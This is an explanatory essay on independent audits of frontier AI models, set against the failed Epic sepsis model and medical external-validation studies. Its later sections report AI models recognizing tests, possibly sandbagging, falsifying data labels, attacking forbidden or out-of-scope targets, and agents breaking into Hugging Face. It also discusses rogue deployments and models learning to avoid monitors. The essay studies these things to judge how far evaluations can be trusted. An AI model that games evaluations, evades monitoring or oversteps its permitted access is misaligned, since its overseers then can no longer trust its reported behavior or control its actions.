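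Being paid by the company under examination doesn't in itself disqualify an auditor. Companies pay their own financial auditors, and this works tolerably well when no single client matters too much to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often regard 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees as the point at which one client's business threatens its independence. They cite Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud its auditor failed to stop, as a warning about auditors that depend on a few large clients. With so few frontier developers, an AI auditor may find it hard to keep each client's share of its fees below such a limit.

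### METR's pilot inside four companies

METR has been unusually open about the terms it accepted. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, those models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

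METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could use in its public report. The companies had no right to approve the final text. METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, when it had to submit some reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

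But any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. Readers know that four companies finished, but they can't find out whether any others started. If companies with worse results are more likely to withdraw, the companies in the final report will look better than the industry as a whole. Private testing on Chatbot Arena had the same weakness.

The companies could also remove or anonymize their own non-public information. METR promised to tell readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

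METR stands by its findings, and there is a good argument for the deal it made. Under stricter terms, some of the companies might have refused to take part, and the public would have learned nothing about their internal models. The report was also no whitewash, since its main conclusion is unflattering to the companies. But given the terms, a reader can't conclude from the report that the four companies are equally safe, or that METR found nothing else embarrassing.

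### The agreements of late 2026

Terms improved for at least a few evaluators during the year. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews. Those on the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission.

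In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months.

| Arrangement | Access | Can the company block publication? | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lowest tier | A narrow review | Yes | Not stated |
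| METR's pilot | Best internal models with reasoning, and some internal information | No, but it could withdraw unannounced before approving its information | Any of its own non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | No | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |

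Evaluators' right to discuss redactions may matter as much as the limits on what companies can redact. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions. A company that removes something damaging therefore can't expect the removal to go unnoticed.

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the findings. The rule guards against publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it could also keep out information that only employees have.

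CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an agreement that lets evaluators interview staff is worth less if the staff are afraid to talk, as Balesni says his former colleagues are.

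Even METR's access at Anthropic has limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture among the information that can be redacted. These exceptions seem reasonable, and few questions in a system card depend on that information. A bigger limitation is that only METR has this access, so other researchers must trust its account much as hospitals had to trust Epic's. METR has less reason than a developer to make the models look good, though.

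### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences visible. Auditors rely on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but assume at the higher levels that it might be lying.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Several versions of a model, with filters off and reasoning visible, plus some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
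| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, decision records and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years, with continuous monitoring | All models in full, and any part of the company | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware and facilities too, with surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

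The authors say the costs are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought the industry could reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year, but AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing had produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report having repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. A reader could easily take the AAL-1 statement to mean that the system is safe. A label that lists what the auditors did not check would make that mistake less likely.

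Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out assessments of this kind, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would benefit if developers had to buy more of them. That is a reason to examine whether the higher levels are worth their price, though it doesn't make the scheme wrong. A few million dollars a year is not much for a frontier developer, but skilled people are harder to find. The paper estimates that specialized safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people full time, so if every developer were suddenly required to have a deep audit, many of the audits could end up shallow.

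The scale also doesn't measure independence. Michigan's team saw far less of Epic's model than an AAL-2 auditor would see of a frontier model, yet the team's result was more useful to hospitals than Epic's because it didn't depend on Epic's choices. An auditor with an employee's access may come to share the company's assumptions about what to measure. Brundage and colleagues recognize this risk. They want auditors to set their own criteria for success and recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit.

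### Rules that require disclosure

In medicine, the main American rules require developers to describe their predictive tools but not to submit them to outside testing. Since January 2025, a federal regulation known as HTI-1 has required makers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how the developer tested a tool, how well it performed, and what any outside testing found. This information would have helped hospitals question Epic's use of billing codes, but it goes only to users, not to the public. The requirements may not last, because the US health department proposed removing them in December 2025.

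Texas has used consumer protection law to reach a similar result with one company. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. (A hallucination is a statement that an AI model has made up.) The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces admitted no wrongdoing, but under a settlement announced in September 2024, it must explain how it defines and calculates such figures when it advertises them.

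The terms of that settlement address the right weakness, because a rate of "severe" hallucinations depends on what counts as severe and who decides, just as Epic's AUROC depended on what counted as sepsis. Publishing the definition lets customers see whether it suits them, but they still can't check the count without the summaries and the underlying records. A hospital that uses the software has access to both, but everyone else has to rely on the company's count.

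California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on their risk assessments. The report must state how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

### Rules and promises that give access

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a company that refuses access. Unlike METR's and Apollo's evaluations, these don't require the developer's consent. But a researcher who doubts a score in a system card can't invoke the Commission's powers.

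The EU's code of practice offers more routine access. Developers that sign it agree to give outside evaluators suitable access, information and time, including the 20 business days. The code doesn't define suitable access. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a large jump in ability, and white-box access when a release decision depends on the result. Signing is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues reported in January that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. The code also excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator, an exception that could matter because so few evaluators are available.

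The American promises of September 2026 are voluntary too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent external auditors. CNBC notes that the promises left open who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to.

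Promising an external audit doesn't necessarily mean promising the auditor an employee's level of access, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. thezvi finds that plausible but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier pledge, because evaluators get only the material that each assessment is judged to need. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may still widen that access. The agreements will be tested when an evaluator finds something OpenAI would rather keep quiet. Apollo's agreement lasts four months, and OpenAI's voluntary promise doesn't oblige it to sign another.

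## Allowing for the differences between a sepsis model and a frontier model

Each check so far has applied a lesson from the Epic Sepsis Model to frontier models. This is an argument by analogy, and it has four steps:

1. Epic designed and ran the tests of its own model, and it stood to gain from a good result.
2. Epic's choices about the label and its timing produced a figure that hospitals could not rely on, even though Epic had calculated it correctly.
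3. Frontier developers make similar choices when they test their own models, and they also stand to gain from a good result.
4. So readers may be unable to rely on a frontier developer's figure either, even if the developer calculated it correctly.

Nobody disputes that Epic tested its own model, and there is good evidence that its figure was unreliable, although Wong and colleagues later found a health system where v1 reached 0.84, so some hospitals would have got the performance Epic promised. SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3 show that choices about grading and set-up can change a frontier model's score substantially. This evidence gives readers a reason to examine the choices behind a figure, but they can't infer the size or direction of the error from it.

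Three conditions held for ESM v1, any of which may not hold for a frontier model. Epic benefited from a high score, the model worked the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, and patients' records eventually showed who had developed sepsis. Without all three, the Epic case doesn't justify concluding that developers' figures are too high and that outsiders will eventually prove it.

### When a low score is good news

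A high AUROC helped Epic sell its model, and a high score on a programming benchmark helps a developer sell a chatbot. In a test for dangerous capabilities, however, a high score may require the developer to delay a release and pay for extra safeguards, while a low score clears the model for release. An error that makes the score too low therefore benefits the developer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four biology tests that OpenAI used to help judge whether Astra had reached Critical, the level above High in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities (the Preparedness Framework). One test asked the model to predict how well three bat coronaviruses could enter cells using proteins from 35 mammals, and OpenAI compared the predictions with unpublished laboratory results. The threshold was 0.75, and the better of two versions of the model scored 0.45. Astra also fell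 short on the other three tests.

A low score can mean little, as a test that OpenAI has since retired shows. The model saw five proteins and had to identify any that would bind to a target. Exactly one of the five always did, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Astra scored 0.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%, against a threshold of 30%. Picking one protein at random would have scored about 20%, so ignorance of biology alone can't explain a zero. Perhaps Astra usually named several proteins, or none, and got no credit. OpenAI distrusted the test mainly because some versions from earlier in training had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable whose name included "single_true".

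Refusals can also lower a score. On 156 questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, Astra scored 48%, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Both figures are above OpenAI's threshold of 36%, so the adjustment didn't change the result. If the threshold had been 55%, Astra would have exceeded it only after the adjustment.

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and the clearest evidence of its effect comes from simulated hacking. In the AISI test that gave a model ten times as many tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. Better tools can also improve performance. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own simulated networks when the harness used compaction, one of the features behind Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3.

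Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards at a score of 40, and its model scores 30 on a small budget. A 59% improvement would raise that score to about 48. A developer that stopped at the small budget would release the model without the safeguards, and would do so without having falsified any results. OpenAI calls avoidable weak elicitation a measurement failure, and it wants evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with the budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's capabilities omits how evaluators elicited them, it is a claim about only one testing configuration.

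The number of attempts matters too, for a reason that doesn't apply in a hospital. A sepsis model that catches 5% of cases is useless, but an attacker can run a hacking model again and again until it works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt cost $50, a success would cost $1,000 on average. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluators report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. The calculation assumes that the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked. This is usually easy in hacking but much harder in biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory.

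A low score can also be correct. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness in cyberattacks and biology partly to Anthropic's having avoided the relevant training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says more generally that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden dangerous capability. Still, a low score doesn't prove that the capability is absent, because current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It mentions that researchers discovered only after one model's release that the model consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users encoded the request in an unusual way.

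### Alarming results that developers have published

OpenAI's handling of Astra's hacking ability doesn't fit the cynical expectation that developers will test for danger half-heartedly and then announce low scores. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that it had, making Astra the first model the company had placed at that level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

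Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with a different one it had memorized. The company then built a test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. When OpenAI's experts tested it against well-defended software, it also escaped a web browser's protections and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system.

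Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Later in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

But an alarming result can also advertise a product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes an OpenAI vice president telling reporters at a briefing that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. A company that wants to find the flaws in its own software before attackers do could take this as a recommendation, and OpenAI offers such defenders access through its Daybreak programme. A developer that says its model is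 the first to pose a critical risk also implies that the model is the best available.

This explains the publicity better than it explains the burdens OpenAI accepted. If OpenAI had only wanted to impress customers, it could have published Astra's hacking results and left the rating at High, which requires less of the company. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to explain as advertising, since a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also warns that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehavior, which doesn't read like advertising.

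The timing may have mattered, however, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before the rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that this incident and the early evidence about Astra added urgency to the company's work on safeguards. A reassuring rating would have been hard to defend then. The Critical rating is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will report an alarming result when the result is strong and the public is watching. It is weaker evidence about how a developer would treat a borderline result in a field where nothing has gone wrong yet.

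Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports a borderline result of this kind. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but the targets would have been just as unrealistic if the model had scored low, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic would then have been as ready to doubt the test.

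### Models that recognize a test

ESM v1 is a formula that gives two patients with the same data the same score, whether the score goes to a nurse or a researcher. A frontier model's response depends on everything in its prompt, and sometimes the prompt looks like a test. Researchers call it "evaluation awareness" when a model recognizes this.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The table gives newer figures, taken from the Astra system card for GPT models and from AISI tests cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) for Claude models.

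| What the evaluators measured | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness in written reasoning, replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Awareness in written reasoning, Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| Unprompted mentions of being tested | Claude Opus 4.5: 11.0% | Claude Opus 4.6: 2.3% |
| Recognition of a test when asked afterwards | Claude Opus 4.5: 12.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.5% |

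Apollo's figure was 50.6% at Astra's highest reasoning effort. The rates depend heavily on the test, so readers can compare models within a row but not between rows.

The two Claude rows show that counting mentions can mislead. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested much less often than Opus 4.5, but recognized tests nearly four times as often when AISI asked. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, has significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always put it into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models, and in every model the classifier could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that they act on it.

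How much this matters depends on what the test measures. A model that recognizes a programming benchmark still has to write code that works, so awareness alone can't raise its score above its real ability. The model could deliberately score lower, which researchers call sandbagging, but Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of this. Awareness is a bigger problem when evaluators want to know how a model tends to behave, because it may behave better in a test than in use.

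Apollo's result for Astra illustrates this. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, about 1/200 the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because testing had lasted only three days and the model so often showed awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions another outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

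OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by making its test resemble real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step, with another model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the gap grew slightly, to about 57%. It should have shrunk if Astra had behaved better only because it knew that the tasks were tests.

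That is fairly good evidence, but it doesn't cover awareness that the models never put into words. The replays were also not perfectly realistic. When OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and Astra's replay side by side, Sol mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the replay were a perfect imitation.

The effect of awareness on behavior is uncertain too. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more often and got inflated safety scores. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then cooperated with misuse somewhat more often, so the ordinary tests may have made it look a little too safe. Anthropic notes that asking "is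 this a test?" may instead be part of how the model spots misuse. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing mentions of a test hardly changed models' answers, and another in which the direction of the effect differed between models.

Awareness of being tested might even make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether using the internet was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra frequently raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, which it was. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of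 what it would do to real ones. But AISI notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they overstepped their limits. A model's belief that its environment is simulated is therefore little reassurance. AISI is running further experiments.

### Harms that leave no record to check against

Michigan could test Epic's model because 2,552 hospitalizations there had met the criteria for sepsis. Developers test for dangerous capabilities because they fear events such as an attack with an engineered virus, and there is no comparable record of such attacks to check a model's scores against. Some claims in a system card can still be checked against results. If a developer says that its model writes good software, customers soon find out whether the software works.

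Without data on outcomes, developers have to rely on experts' opinions about what score would be dangerous. OpenAI chose its threshold for the coronavirus test after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting one is difficult. Even a well-chosen threshold wouldn't give the chance of an attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that benchmark scores for hacking do not estimate the probability of real incidents. Part of the reason, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, is that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it would attempt the task or how reliably it would succeed.

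Smaller incidents can partly fill this gap. One incident is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen, and it can lead a developer to raise a risk estimate that tests had left too low. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as "low", up from "very low" previously. The company attributes the change to recent disclosures of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

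Incidents also help developers design tests. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been working on and placed a tempting but forbidden target beside each one. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the target in 56% of runs. The launch announcement two days later gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. Astra never went after the target. The test can evidently detect this kind of misbehavior, since it caught the older model, and few danger tests have that kind of evidence behind them. But it may detect only misbehavior close to the original incident. In AISI's simulated challenges, Astra attacked forbidden targets in 12% of runs when the instructions did not mention the internet.

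However, incidents can't supply a reliable rate. To calculate sensitivity, Michigan needed to know about the sepsis cases the model had missed. Like Epic's billing codes, a list of incidents contains only the cases that someone noticed, so a model that is good at avoiding detection would have a short list.

An absence of incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. In OpenAI's 54,218 replayed tasks, the monitor never flagged Astra for misbehavior that was part of a broader plan. Even if the monitor misses nothing, this is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000 tasks. For catastrophes, the natural trial is a year, and there have been very few. Four years without a catastrophe would, by themselves, rule out only an annual probability above about 53%, with 95% confidence.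 A high probability isn't likely just because the record can't rule it out, but confidence that the risk is high or low has to come from something other than the record so far. Models also change so quickly that a quiet year with one generation is little evidence about the next.

Developers find more incidents inside their own companies than become public, and outsiders could learn more from these. METR has proposed a way to analyze them that includes checking whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. If a developer trains a model not to do whatever its monitor flags, the number of flags will fall whether the model has learned to behave well or only to avoid the monitor. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how the developer used the flags in training as well as how many there were. Michigan's researchers already had their own patients' records, but the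 records of flags and training belong to the developer.

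## How often developers' figures hold up under outside tests

Michigan's result for ESM v1 attracted attention because it was so far below Epic's figures. Readers can't judge what to expect from the next developer's claim by one failure. They need to know how often a figure falls when someone tests the model elsewhere, and by how much. Medicine is a good place to look because researchers have published prediction models for decades and retested hundreds of them.

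### What happens to published medical models

In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) took 1,382 models for diseases of the heart and circulation, published between 1990 and March 2015, and searched for every later test of them on new patients. They found 2,030 tests. About four in five of the tests that reported an AUROC gave a lower one than the original. The median AUROC was 0.77 on the patients used to build the models and 0.73 on new ones.

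A fall of 0.04 means more than it seems to, because guessing already scores 0.5. Wessler and colleagues therefore measure the change as a share of the model's skill above guessing:

change = (new AUROC − original AUROC) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

Measuring skill as the score above 0.5, the level of chance, a model that falls from 0.80 to 0.74 has lost 20% of its skill. The median loss across the tests was 11%. A quarter of the tests found a loss of more than 32%, and another quarter found a gain of at least 2.7%. Epic's model lost 50% of its skill at Michigan compared with the low end of Epic's range, and 61% compared with the high end. Michigan's result is therefore in the worst quarter, though not unprecedented.

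Other reviews found falls of similar size. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (2015) followed 127 new models, of which 32 had been tested on outside patients. The median fall in AUROC was 0.05. AUROC fell by at least 0.03 for nineteen models and rose by that much for none. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared results for 86 programs that read medical images. On data from elsewhere, 81% of the programs did worse, 49% by at least 0.05 and 24% by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The review found no feature of the studies that predicted which programs' performance would fall most.

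The heart models' AUROCs probably fell partly because the original figures came from the patients used to build the models, so coincidences in those patients' data inflated the figures. A developer can avoid this by setting some patients aside and testing only on them, so a figure obtained that way should fall less in outside tests.

A single outside test can also be wrong by chance. In Wessler and colleagues' collection, the median test had 861 patients, and the median number who had the predicted event was 68. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.75 from a test of that size has a margin of error of about 0.07. If a developer reported 0.75 and such a test found 0.70, the difference would therefore be weak evidence that the developer's figure was too high. Michigan's test had 2,552 sepsis cases, which reduced the margin to 0.01.

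These rates cover only models that someone tested on outside data, and most models are never tested that way. Wessler and colleagues found no outside test for 58% of the models in their sample. *Prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk in the general population* found that researchers had tested 36% of such models on outside data, and that independent investigators had tested only 19%. In the 2015 review, a new model had a 16% chance of being tested by different authors within five years. The untested models could be better or worse than the tested ones. Yu and colleagues add that publication bias may have affected their sample, since teams may not publish results showing that their program failed elsewhere.

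Researchers can avoid that bias by choosing the models and running the tests themselves. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) ran 158 tests of 104 models on patient data from 17 clinical trials. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in these tests, and the median loss of skill was 49%, so Epic's loss at Michigan looks ordinary by comparison.

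### New patients and new evaluators

Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of that loss to the patients in the trials. Patients are easier to rank by risk when they differ a lot. A model that relies on age can do well with people aged 20 to 90 and badly with people aged 65 to 70, even if every risk it calculates is correct. Clinical trials usually admit a narrow range of patients, so models tend to have lower AUROCs in trials.

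To measure this effect, the researchers calculated the AUROC each model would have had in the trial if its risk estimates had been exactly right. The models for heart attacks and related emergencies had a median AUROC of 0.76 originally and 0.70 in the trials. Perfectly accurate risk estimates would have given only 0.71, so errors in the models explain little of the drop. A hospital with patients like those in the trials would still get a model that ranks them less well than the original figure suggests.

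Wessler and colleagues had clinicians judge how closely the new patients resembled the original ones, based on details such as where the patients were recruited and how doctors treated them.

| Resemblance to the original patients | Tests | Median AUROC | Median loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 123 | 0.78 | 3.7% |
| Moderate | 862 | 0.75 | 9.0% |
| Distant | 717 | 0.70 | 17.2% |

A hospital that closely resembles the developer's test sites can expect a model to perform nearly as well as the developer reported. Epic did not name the three organizations whose data it used for ESM v1, so its customers could not tell how closely they resembled those organizations.

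Results also depended on who ran the test. When a model's authors tested it on new patients in the paper that introduced it, the model kept 9.8 percentage points more of its skill than when unconnected researchers tested it (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 14.2). For a model with an AUROC of 0.77, that is a difference of about 0.03. When the original authors published their test in a later paper, the advantage was 7.3 points, which could be due to chance. After adjustment for other features of the studies, testing a model on a population distantly related to the original one reduced its retained skill by 9.8 points, about as much as a change of evaluator did.

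The 2015 review suggests that who conducts the outside test has a smaller effect. The median fall was 0.04 when the original authors took part and 0.05 when they did not.

The original authors' advantage may be honest, since they know exactly how they defined each input and outcome, while an outsider may have to guess. But they can also leave an unflattering test out of the paper without readers knowing. Wessler and colleagues did not compare authors who were selling a product with authors who were not, so their figure for the effect of authorship may be too low for a company like Epic, which had customers to persuade.

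### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Even a fair outside test measures a model's performance only in the place where it was tested. Researchers have tested the logistic EuroSCORE, a formula for predicting deaths after heart surgery, 94 times. Its AUROC ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.90. None of the ten most-tested models in Wessler and colleagues' review did well everywhere.

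ESM v1's performance also varied between hospitals. A 2023 study compared nine of them, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A higher rate of sepsis doesn't in itself lower an AUROC. The researchers suggest that the model did worse because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

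Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested v1 on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. They report that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within six hours of an alert, with a PPV of 7.6%, both lower than Michigan's 33% and 12%. When they counted sepsis at any time during the stay, sensitivity rose to 41% and PPV to 31%, but half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

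The 14.7% sensitivity needs as much scrutiny as a vendor's figure would. The team found 5,433 sepsis cases but divided by only 3,730, because its six-hour calculation counted 1,703 sepsis patients whose alerts came at other times as not having sepsis. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity is 10%. But the team also reported that 1,126 patients had an alert in the six hours before sepsis, about twice the 550 used to calculate the 14.7%. Detecting 1,126 of the 5,433 cases would mean a sensitivity of 21% and a positive predictive value of 16%.

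The Houston software also displayed an alert only when a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient with a score of at least 6. Staff saw alerts in 5% of visits, whereas 18% of Michigan's hospitalizations reached that score. Ostermayer and colleagues measured the alerts that staff saw. That matters to the hospital, but a low result could reflect how the hospital displayed the alerts as well as how well the model predicted sepsis. The model missed most sepsis cases by any of these measures.

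### The second version

Epic's claims about ESM v2 have held up much better. Epic made several changes that critics of v1 had asked for. It trained v2 on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and according to Wong and colleagues, the revision also addressed earlier concerns about method, including the use of antibiotics as an input. Epic changed the calculation too, and ESM v2 is a gradient-boosted tree model. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests on the patient's data, and training adds trees one at a time, each designed to correct errors that the earlier ones left.

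Andrew Wong and colleagues followed v2 at four American health systems from the day each switched it on. The study covered 227,091 encounters, of which 7,401 involved sepsis. Wong and his coauthor Karandeep Singh had found in 2021 that v1 performed poorly, so a more lenient evaluator does not explain the better result.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
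| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians recognized it | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV when catching 60% of cases | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for v2. The AUROC was just below that range at Michigan, within it at Oregon and above it at the other two health systems. The studies at Mass General Brigham and Tufts, which scored v2 per patient, found 0.89 and 0.86. In five of the six health systems, v2 did at least as well as the bottom of Epic's range.

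The second row of AUROCs addresses v1's most damaging weakness, its dependence on what doctors had already decided. The researchers excluded every score recorded after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. AUROCs fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas a similar cut-off had lowered v1's from 0.62 to 0.47 at Michigan. ESM v2 evidently depends much less on doctors' earlier decisions.

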